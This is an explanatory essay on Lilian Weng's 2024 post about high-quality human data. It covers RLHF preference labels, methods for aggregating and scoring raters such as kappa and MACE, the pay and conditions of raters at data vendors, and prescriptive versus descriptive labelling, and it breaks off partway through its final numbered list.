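# Lilian Weng's essay "Thinking about High-Quality Human Data" (February 2024)

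## The essay and its claim that data work is undervalued

Many machine learning systems are trained partly on examples that people have judged. For instance, a person might mark a comment "harmful" or "harmless", or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Such a judgment is called a label, and the person who makes it is a rater (often "annotator" in the literature). Lilian Weng's *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data*, published on her blog, Lil'Log, on 5 February 2024, is about how to get reliable labels from raters and how to find unreliable labels afterwards.

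The essay is short, a 21-minute read by the blog's estimate, and has two halves. The first covers how to combine human raters' labels and what to do when raters disagree. The second takes the dataset as finished and looks at how a model behaves during training to find labels that are probably wrong. Weng surveys other people's papers and reports no experiment of her own, which fits a blog she introduces as her "learning notes". She thanks Ian Kivlichan for many of the pointers, including one to a 1907 paper in *Nature* about a crowd guessing the weight of an ox.

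Weng wrote the essay while at OpenAI, where her team had worked on building safe default behaviour into the company's models. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back, as Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026).

### Preference labels and RLHF

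Weng names two sources of labels. The older one is ordinary classification, in which a rater puts an item into one of several categories. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train a language model towards replies that people preferred.

A preference label records which of two replies a rater picked. One example comes from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic, part of which Yeh, Wang and colleagues re-examined in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025). A user who has been asking a chatbot for date ideas likes the suggestion of board games and asks whether there are any others. In one reply, the chatbot calls itself an expert on board games and offers to design a custom game for the couple. In the other, it suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a long walk and cooking together.

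Developers collect many thousands of these and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes the place of the raters, who never see most of these replies, so mistakes or habits in the raters' labels can carry over to the chatbot.

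To turn choices into numbers, developers usually take the difference between the two scores and convert it into a probability (statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model):

probability that a rater prefers reply B to reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives the board-game reply, A, a score of 0.3 and the reply about dancing and beaches, B, a score of 1.5. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a rater picks B is about 77%. Training then shifts the scores to make the rater's actual label more probable, with a larger shift the less probable the model had considered that label. If the label is B, the prediction is off by 23 percentage points and the correction is small. If the label is A, the prediction is off by 77 points, so the correction is more than three times as strong and in the other direction.

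Yeh and colleagues class the rater's choice of reply A in the Anthropic dataset as a plain mistake, since that reply does not answer the question. Even a few such labels are worth finding because a wrong label on an otherwise clear case shifts the scores more than a right one does.

It also explains why Weng can say, in a parenthesis, that RLHF labelling "can be constructed as classification format". The item is a prompt with two replies, the classes are "A is better" and "B is better", and the formula is the standard one for a two-way classifier. So classification tools also apply to RLHF labelling, including vote counting, measures of agreement between raters, and methods for finding mislabelled items.

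A two-way label cannot record how much better the preferred reply is, or that neither was any good. Yeh and colleagues found cases where both replies gave a user harmful advice, in one instance about burgling a neighbour, and the rater still had to choose one as better. They recommend adding the options "both are good" and "both are bad". Weng's point would still hold with four classes instead of two, though the simple formula above would need extending.

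### The three steps

Weng divides the collection of human data into three steps. The first is to design a task that is clear and no more complicated than necessary. She notes that detailed guidelines help, but that very long ones are useful only after raters have had a fair amount of training in them. The second step is to choose and train a pool of raters whose skills match the task and whose judgment is consistent. After the initial training, they need regular feedback and calibration sessions, in which they check their standards against an agreed one. The third step is to collect the labels and aggregate them, which means combining several raters' labels for an item into a single answer. Weng says machine learning has the most to offer in this step.

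Of these steps, task design gets two sentences in the opening list and rater training gets three. Nearly all the rest of the essay covers statistical and machine learning methods for use once the labels exist. Weng writes that human data collection comes down to "attention to details and careful execution", which are hard to survey because few people publish papers about them. A reader will learn little from the essay about how to write a guideline or run a calibration session, beyond the fact that both matter.

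### What people produce for AI training in 2026

Weng was thinking of labels that people choose quickly from a short list. In 2026 AI companies still buy those, but they now spend much of their human-data money on longer work by specialists. One large supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that hires professionals as contractors. About 30,000 people work for it by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

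Some of these people write or grade expert answers. Others write tasks and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging whether a model did the job. For a contract-review task, a lawyer might list the clauses a competent answer must flag. A newer product is the reinforcement learning environment, a working imitation of office software in which an AI agent attempts a task and receives a score. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such imitations of programs like Excel, Salesforce and Slack. Lazarus, in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026), compares these environments to flight simulators. Mercor's experts supply the tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run.

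This work is quite different from picking reply A or reply B. When five raters label the same comment, one can count their votes, but five lawyers who each write a rubric for the same contract produce five different documents that can't be tallied. Grading still involves labels, because someone or something must decide whether a given answer meets a given criterion, which is a binary label. One can also measure how often two experts agree when they apply the same rubric. Much of what Weng surveys therefore still applies to grading, but much less of it applies to writing tasks.

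### One sentence, one citation

In the essay's first paragraph, Weng writes that the community "knows the value of high quality data", yet there is a "subtle impression" that everyone would rather do the model work than the data work. She supports this with one citation and never returns to it, so the claim depends on the paper whose title she is quoting, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues.

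Between May and July 2020, the Google Research team interviewed 53 people who build AI systems, for about 75 minutes each. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Their systems dealt with areas such as cancer, crop disease, loans, landslides and poaching.

The central idea is the data cascade, which Sambasivan and colleagues define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", with harm that builds up over time. In one case, developers trained eye-disease detection models on clean images, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. In another, a team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and the rangers disputed the predictions. Most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Such cascades emerge slowly, some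 after two or three years.

Of the people interviewed, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more in a given project. Most of the causes had little to do with raters. They included cameras that moved in the wind, changes in the weather, and missing documentation. A few concerned labels. A developer working on insurance claims said that the recorded answer was inaccurate for 10–15% of past decisions, and that nobody could go back and correct it.

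The interviewees said that new models bring publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and go unrewarded. Their clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling. The interviewees also said that university courses use small, clean, ready-made datasets. Computer science curricula did not cover how to train raters or design a labelling task, but 74% of the interviewees ended up collecting data from scratch.

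This is good evidence that a group of experienced people felt this way, but weaker evidence about machine learning as a whole, and the paper's fame has made that difference easy to miss. The sentence in the title comes from one practitioner in Indian healthcare. The percentages are based on what people said about their own projects. The researchers coded these accounts from transcripts and did not measure how far they agreed with each other in the coding. They explain, as qualitative researchers often do, that the codes were part of their process and not a result, but sorting interviews into categories is also a form of labelling. They found participants through professional networks and personal contacts, so the 92% figure describes these 53 people and cannot be used as a rate for the industry.

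The findings also have limited reach because Sambasivan and colleagues studied high-stakes applications, many of them in places with little existing data. They believe the same problems may occur across AI development, but they did not study that or RLHF. They also partly inferred from the cascades that data work is undervalued, though cascades can have other causes, since even a team that values its data highly can lose a camera to the wind.

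### What firms pay for data

The most obvious objection to Weng's remark is that companies spend heavily on data work. Scale AI, another supplier of labelled data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Zhu and Kang in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. These figures are from *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, by reporters at The Information who saw the company's financial documents. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

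Lazarus gives a larger figure, $2 billion in annual recurring revenue as of June 2026, but such figures multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, which overstates what a company growing this fast has earned over the past year. In November, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which reflects what investors expect. The $614 million is the better measure of what customers have paid, but it is gross revenue, and Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same report.

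So AI developers plainly value data enough to pay for it. Weng had acknowledged that the community knows what good data is worth, and her complaint was about which work people want to do. A company can buy data from outside while none of its own staff want to produce it. Sambasivan and colleagues had already noted that practitioners treated data collection as a non-technical task to hand to others.

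### The standing of data work among researchers

The most relevant later source on this point is a position paper by Yeh and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. It argues that research on alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values and goals) has concentrated on reward models and training algorithms and has tended to assume that the preference labels are correct, although a better algorithm will learn the wrong thing more efficiently if the labels are poor.

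To support this, they reviewed part of the Anthropic dataset by hand and sorted the causes of unreliable labels into six groups. Two concern the replies: both are harmful, or both are wrong or irrelevant. The other four are outright mistakes, questions that depend on the user's taste, raters who use different criteria, and raters who use the same criteria but different thresholds. Among the items on which their own raters agreed least, mistakes accounted for 2%, differing thresholds for 37%, differing criteria for 29% and matters of taste for 28%. These figures come from a hard subset of one dataset, so they do not give an error rate for preference labels in general. They suggest that a company that only looks for careless raters will miss the causes of most disagreement in its labels.

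Whether alignment research neglects data is a separate question. Yeh and colleagues base their answer on a reading of the literature, without counting papers, citations or jobs. The strongest version of the claim is hard to square with their own references, which show that people do publish work on data. They cite PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and several studies in which a small, well-chosen training set beat a much larger one. It remains plausible that this work gets less attention than new algorithms do, but nobody cited here has measured the difference. The evidence is still testimony from 2020 and the judgment of researchers who would like the balance to change.

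### The pay and security of raters

High spending on data is also a poor measure of how raters fare. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That is a respectable average of roughly $130 each. Foody writes of more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid", but if 30,000 is the number working on a given day, that is well under 1% of the network.

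Pay varies widely around the average. AI Productivity, a trade site whose figures deserve some caution, lists up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a marketer captioning videos. The lowest-paid on its list were raters labelling data for Meta at $21 an hour, whose work is close to the labelling that Weng describes. The site also reports that in late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended their project, which had employed about 5,000 people, and offered new work at $16 an hour.

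Even better-paid workers have little security. In the first-person account *I Work in Hollywood*, the writer signed up for 20 hours a week over two months, got about 10 hours a week for two weeks, and then lost the project one morning without notice. Moneywise reports complaints of intrusive surveillance, and legal cases, still open at the time, over whether Mercor controls its contractors so closely that they are employees. In March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of the company's data, including contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans and facial biometrics, and by April there was a class action in California. Lazarus adds that the stolen data included internal records of how Anthropic labels its safety data. Some raters also suspect that their work is helping to end their own careers. According to Futurism, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor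 told the Wall Street Journal of joking with friends about "training AI to take my job someday".

Mercor is a single, unusually visible company, so this evidence does not describe raters everywhere. But pay and conditions affect the labels as well as the people who produce them. A startup founder told Sambasivan and colleagues about a community health worker in India who had once collected data carefully, but stopped trying after seeing that the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month regardless. In a few projects, field workers who received nothing extra, or a fee per task, made data up. But high payments sometimes led collectors to gather too many cases of one kind, which skewed the dataset. One Indian healthcare team had better results from showing its collectors, as they worked, how good their data was.

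## Choosing raters and combining their labels

The Indian healthcare team had to measure the quality of its collectors' data before it could show them the results. Developers usually measure the quality of labels by slipping in gold items, for which they already know the right answer. Gold items also help developers check whether the training and calibration that Weng recommends have worked. In a calibration session, for instance, raters might label the same 20 comments separately and then compare their labels with the gold ones. If most raters mislabel the same comment, the guideline is probably unclear, but if one rater mislabels many comments, the problem is more likely with that rater.

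Suppose there are two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and each rater gets ten gold items, five of each kind. If the pass mark is eight, someone clicking at random has about a 5% chance of passing, and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 15, those chances fall to about 2% and 1%. The mix of gold items also matters. If nine in ten are harmless, a rater who marks everything "harmless" without reading it scores 90%.

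Developers can use gold items as an entrance test or hide them among the ordinary work. Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, a 2017 comparison that Weng cites, point out that many raters won't take an unpaid test, while hidden items mean paying for answers the developer already has. They also found that test scores had limited use for weighting each rater's labels. In a dataset with 20 raters per item, a 20-question entrance test changed the accuracy of the final labels by at most 0.1 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. With only three raters per item, simulated tests usually improved accuracy, by up to 1.35 points. Entrance tests also let developers turn bad raters away before paying them, a benefit these figures don't include.

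### Why many raters can beat one

Weng introduces the "wisdom of the crowd" with a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where competitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports that the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198. Individual guesses were much less accurate. Half of them were more than 3.7% below the median or more than 2.4% above it.

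Both weights in the article are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's worksheets and found copying errors. The median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the error was 11 pounds instead of 9. The mean of the guesses, which Galton published later that month after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. The match was partly luck, because the low guesses were further out than the high ones and happened to pull the mean down to the true weight, so this one result isn't a reason to prefer means to medians.

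It is also unclear how ordinary the crowd was. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that many competitors had trained for such contests and compared notes after them. Galton replied that the roughly 800 competitors were too many, and their guesses too varied, for most of them to be experts. But by Galton's own account the crowd included butchers and farmers, so the contest is weak evidence about raters who know nothing about the subject.

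The idea behind crowdsourcing is at least 122 years older than Galton's article, which Weng calls "probably the earliest mention" of how it would work. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the result now called the jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. Galton added a comparison between a real crowd's answer and the correct one.

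If five raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that all five are right (33%), that exactly four are right (41%), and that exactly three are right (20%). By the same theorem, majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

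All this depends on raters making their errors independently. Suppose one comment in ten contains a coded threat that every rater takes for a joke, and each rater is right 89% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right about 80% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right only about 89% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90% because they would all miss the coded threats.

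### Mechanical Turk against the experts

In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) tested paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Computational linguists had already ranked the output of 11 systems that translated German news into English. Callison-Burch had five workers complete each of the same 200 screens of translations. Each screen showed a German sentence, a professional translation and five machine translations, which the worker ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed. The nearly 1,000 completed screens cost $9.75, or about a cent each.

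Callison-Burch then compared the translations two at a time and counted how often the crowd and an expert gave the same verdict (A better, B better, or a tie). Random guessing would match the expert about 33% of the time. A single worker agreed with the experts 41% of the time, and five workers with equal votes agreed with them 53% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, so the crowd could not reasonably be expected to do better than that.

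Equally weighted votes did worse partly because the busiest worker, who completed about 190 screens, agreed with the experts no more often than random clicking would. Callison-Burch tried two ways to reduce such workers' influence. One weighted each worker's votes by how often their first ten judgments agreed with the experts'. The other needed no experts and weighted votes by agreement with the other workers over the whole dataset. With either method, the combined votes of five workers reached about the experts' 58%. But the weights made almost no difference to the overall ranking of the 11 systems, presumably because random errors cancel out over so many sentences. Weighting is most useful when individual labels matter, as in training data.

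In a harder test, Callison-Burch paid workers ten cents a sentence to write translations themselves. Weng says that they did this "with reference to MT outputs", but the instructions told them not to use machine translation (MT). Many pasted it in anyway. Callison-Burch paid a second group to run the sentences through two online translation systems and flag any submission that looked like their output. He then dropped every worker whose translations were flagged 30% of the time or more.

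The remaining translations were good. Callison-Burch scored them with Bleu, which measures overlap in wording with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 1. Professionals averaged 0.54 when compared with one another. The crowd scored 0.52 for Chinese, 0.50 for Spanish and 0.48 for German, but only 0.33 for French. An online translation system scored between 0.24 and 0.41 for these languages.

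### Majority vote, raw agreement and kappa

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, which counts every rater equally and picks the most common label. More raters do not always help. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that when five raters split 3–2, a sixth can only confirm the result or create a tie.

To give some raters more weight than others, a developer needs a score for each of them. Raw agreement, the percentage of other raters who gave the same label, is the easiest to compute, and Callison-Burch's second set of weights was a version of it. The trouble is that raters often agree by accident, especially when there are few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

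kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In both cases below, two raters label 100 comments and agree on 90.

| | Balanced labels | Mostly harmless |
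|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 45 | 0 |
| Both say "harmless" | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first says "harmful" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "harmful" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced case, each rater uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. In the other case, each rater says "harmless" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly higher than the raters' actual agreement.

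Weng warns that the correction for chance may be too large when one label is much more common than the other. Whether that is a fault depends on the score's purpose. In the second case, each rater flagged five comments, but they never flagged the same one. That should worry a company trying to find harmful comments, so the low kappa is appropriate. But kappa can be a poor guide to which raters are accurate. Hovy and colleagues tested this on a task where raters chose the meaning of a word and nearly all of them correctly picked the same few labels. A rater's average kappa correlated with true accuracy at only 0.13, compared with 0.81 for raw agreement. On two other tasks, kappa's correlation with accuracy was much higher, at 0.70 and 0.80. It is safest to publish the full table of counts alongside the score.

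Weng cites Landis and Koch (1977) for kappa, but Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960. Landis and Koch are better known for their verbal scale, which many people still use although its cut-offs are arbitrary. On that scale, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, because raters who misread a guideline in the same way will still agree. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) therefore recommends measuring validity (whether the labels are right) as well as reliability wherever possible. Developers can also raise agreement without improving the labels. As Hovy and colleagues note, removing the rater who disagrees most always raises the score, and developers could repeat this until only one rater remained.

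### How MACE estimates whom to trust

If a developer knew the right labels, it would be easy to see which raters to trust, and if the developer knew which raters to trust, it would be easy to work out the labels. MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, estimates both at once. Hovy and colleagues built it to deal with spammers, people who answer without reading in order to finish more paid tasks. It rests on a deliberately simple story about where labels come from:

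1. Each item has a hidden true label. Before anyone has labelled the item, every label is equally likely.
2. On each item, a rater is either trying or spamming. The probability of trying is the rater's trustworthiness.
3. A rater who is trying always records the true label.
4. A rater who is spamming ignores the item and draws a label from a personal pattern, such as always "harmless" or an even split.

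Hovy and colleagues can see only the recorded labels, so they estimate the rest with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. It starts from random values for each rater's trustworthiness and spamming pattern. The first step treats these values as correct and computes how probable each possible true label is for each item, and how probable it is that each rater was spamming on that item. The second step treats those probabilities as correct and uses them to re-estimate the values. They repeat the two steps 50 times. Because a bad start can lead to a bad answer, they run the whole procedure from 100 random starts and keep the result that makes the recorded labels most probable. If some gold labels are available, the program can hold them fixed while it estimates everything else.

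Suppose the program's final trustworthiness estimates are 0.9 for Ana and 0.3 each for Ben and Carl, and all three choose either label with equal probability when they spam. Ana labels a comment harmful, and Ben and Carl label it harmless. Ana records the true label with probability 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95, because she is right by chance half the time when she spams. For Ben and Carl, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 each.

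- If the comment is harmful, the chance of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116.
- If it is harmless, the chance is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021.

The probability of "harmful" is 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021), or about 85%, although a majority vote would have given "harmless". Outweighing Ana would take five raters like Ben.

Weng describes this last stage as a majority vote weighted by trustworthiness, which is approximately right, but such a vote can give a different answer from the full calculation. Ana would lose a weighted vote against four raters like Ben by 0.9 to 1.2, but the full calculation still makes "harmful" the more likely label, at 61%.

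Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels that also had gold labels from experts. MACE was 93% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for majority vote. On the order of events it scored 94% against 93%, and both methods scored 99% on word meanings. The gains were small because most raters in those datasets were usually right. The advantage was much larger in simulated pools where most raters were spammers. MACE also estimates how certain each label is. Leaving out the 10% of items with the least certain labels raised its accuracy to 95% on the first task and 97% on the second. A developer could send those items to an expert.

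### When such models fail

The third step of the story is false, as Hovy and colleagues acknowledge, because people who are trying still make mistakes. MACE counts an honest error on a hard item as spamming, which can lower the score of a careful rater who happened to get the hard items.

More seriously, MACE treats raters' errors as independent. Suppose four of five raters mistake a coded threat for a joke and the fifth understands it. The calculation will usually favour the majority's label and lower the fifth rater's trustworthiness score. If this happens often enough, the best rater in the pool ends up with the lowest score. More labels from the same people do not correct this, though gold labels on a few such comments could. MACE also assumes that every item has a single right answer. On items that don't, a low score may just reflect an unusual opinion.

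Raters who have labelled only a few items are hard to score. Zheng and colleagues found that most raters in their data had labelled few items, while a small number did much of the work. They compared 17 ways of combining answers on five datasets, and no method was consistently best. The 17 included Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which is similar to MACE, but not MACE itself. Dawid and Skene's model estimates how often each rater gives each answer for each true label. When there are only two labels, the two models can describe the same patterns of error, provided the rater does no worse than chance.

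The table shows the percentage of items each method got right in Zheng and colleagues' tests on the four datasets with fixed answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best of all methods | Worst of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two product listings the same item? | 89.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 64.6 |
| Is a tweet positive? | 93.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| How relevant is a web page? | 54.2 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 45.3 |
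| How adult is a website? | 36.0 | 36.1 | 36.5 | 35.3 |

The product listings show why it helps to keep separate error rates for each label. One visible difference proves that two listings are different items, but a rater must check every detail to be sure that they are the same. Raters were therefore good at spotting different items and poor at recognising identical ones. A single accuracy figure for each rater would hide this difference. On the website task, by contrast, no statistical method made the labels reliable. On the fifth dataset, where raters gave numbers, the plain mean beat every more elaborate method, as it had with the ox.

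More complicated models, including those that estimate each item's difficulty, did not do noticeably better and sometimes took over an hour. Zheng and colleagues recommend majority vote when each item has more than about 20 labels, and Dawid and Skene's method, published almost four decades earlier in 1979, for anyone who wants better results with little extra effort. These findings suggest that, once a sensible method is in use, money is often better spent on clearer tasks and better raters.

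### Fatigue, chatbots and other shared errors

Working conditions may be another source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful work change which chatbot replies raters prefer. Suppose rested raters split evenly between a warm reply and a brisk one, but 70% of strained raters pick the warm one. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, 56% of all labels will favor the warm reply. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would estimate that 56% more precisely but wouldn't correct it. A reward model trained on these labels would score the warm reply about 0.24 higher, and the chatbot would learn to be warmer than rested people want.

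Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested this hypothesis. They offer five predictions, a method for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study. Most of the public evidence they know of on strain among raters comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and much less comes from choosing between replies. Public datasets rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks. The companies that employ raters have these records, and could give the same pairs of replies to rested and tired raters to see whether their choices differ.

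The evidence that raters hand their work to chatbots is firmer. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked online workers to summarise texts and estimated that about 30% used a language model when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. The experiments date from 2023 and involved writing, so the rate for choosing between two labels today could be quite different.

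The similarity between the answers matters more than their quality. If three of five raters copy their answers from the same chatbot, they always form a majority, so the final label is the chatbot's. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, so are the final labels, whereas five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would reach 94%. MACE would make this worse, because three raters who always agree look very trustworthy. The same problem arises when a company replaces its raters with several copies of one model. A strong model in 2026 may well be more accurate than a hurried rater, so the labels could improve overall, but the copies would still make the same errors. Gold items can catch those errors only if the people who wrote the gold labels did not use the same model.

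## Handling disagreement that is not error

Majority vote and MACE both assume that each item has one right label. That is reasonable when the question is whether two listings describe the same product, but less so for a joke about religion, which one careful rater may find hateful and another harmless. Before collecting labels on material like this, a developer has to decide whether raters should all apply one rule or give their own views.

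### The case against a single truth

Weng introduces the problem with *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty that lists seven "myths" about human labelling. The main one is that every item has a single correct interpretation. Aroyo and Welty argue that many items have several, so disagreement can be useful information about an item. They also argue that more detailed guidelines don't always make raters agree. Better instructions help when the task was badly explained, but not when people hold different opinions. They add that experts are not always better than lay raters, and that a correct label can go out of date, as with news events.

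According to a summary by Chuniversiteit, these conclusions come from experience with various labelling projects. They are good evidence that such problems occur, but don't show how common they are. Plank (2022) similarly argues in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, also a position paper, that projects that try to minimise variation between raters assume a single truth exists.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

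In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named two approaches to labelling, prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one stated rule, whatever they think of it. A social media company needs this to train a filter on its own content policy. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, which suits a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ.

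Prescriptive labelling needs guidelines that cover almost every case, and raters trained to use them. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Someone also has to decide whose belief becomes the rule, although outsiders can read a written rule and object to it. Descriptive labelling avoids most of that work but needs far more raters, with dozens or even hundreds per item to get a representative picture of opinion. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 raters but covered only 15 examples. Descriptive labels also record differing views without settling what a filter should remove.

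To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
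| Control | Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters. It is low in the descriptive group despite 74% agreement because raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

Raters in the control group were supposed to apply a standard, but they agreed no more than people who were giving their personal opinions, presumably because they filled the gaps in the short definition with their own views. Their labels therefore neither reflect a consistent policy nor serve as a proper survey of opinion. In her table of pros and cons, Weng mistakenly lists as a drawback of prescriptive labelling that it cannot "capture an interpretable diversity of beliefs or consistently encode one specific belief". Encoding one belief consistently is the purpose of prescriptive labelling. In the original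 paper, the quoted description applies to datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches.

The choice also determines what a low kappa means. In a prescriptive project, it means that either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the developer should look at the disputed items to find out which. In a descriptive project, it may mean that people are divided, which could be the project's main finding, or that the raters were careless, and kappa cannot distinguish between these causes.

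Much RLHF labelling probably resembles the control group, since "pick the more helpful reply" sets a standard without defining it in much detail. A detailed guideline could settle many of the disagreements that Yeh and colleagues attribute to differing criteria or thresholds. Whether it should settle them depends on what the model is for. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in toxicity detection, developers should train and test it on labels that represent those users' preferences.

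### Who disagrees, and about what

Disagreement can depend on who the raters are, which suggests that it isn't only carelessness. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of American raters: people who identify as African American, as LGBTQ, and as neither. (Weng thanks one of the co-authors, Ian Kivlichan, in her essay.) All three pools labelled the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled identity-related comments.

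Every rater first had to score at least 75% on a screening test, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test so that it would not teach raters the "right" answers. However, the raters were all aged 18 to 35. Statistical significance also means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, not that the difference is large or that one member of a group can represent the rest.

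Disagreement also varies by topic. Weng describes a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues compared how safety professionals and crowd raters labelled chatbot conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. The two groups agreed most on the benign and extreme conversations. By topic, agreement ranged from 0.96 for violence and gore to 0.25 for personal topics.

Weng calls these figures agreement rates in her text and correlations in her caption, and the two can differ greatly. If the crowd always chose a label one step more severe than the professionals, the correlation would be perfect and the agreement rate zero. With four labels, random clicking would produce an agreement rate of 0.25, whereas a correlation of 0.25 indicates a weak tendency for the two groups' ratings to rise and fall together. On either reading, the groups were far closer on violence than on personal topics.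 But a low figure does not show that the crowd was wrong, since the professionals may have applied a different standard.

Some disagreement is still worth removing, and Weng uses a 2023 taxonomy of its causes by Zhang and colleagues to identify two such kinds, random errors and raters' inconsistency with themselves. When the instructions are vague, the developer should rewrite them, and when a comment is ambiguous out of context, raters may need to see the conversation around it, but neither change will resolve a difference in values.

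### Removing raters' inconsistency with themselves

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to estimate how much disagreement would remain if nobody slipped. They define a rater's primary label as the one that rater would give most often if asked about the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. The method has four steps:

1. Ask some raters about the same item twice, and count how often they contradict themselves.
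2. Use that count to estimate the flip rate, which is the chance that any one label differs from the rater's primary label.
3. Correct the share of raters behind each label for these flips.
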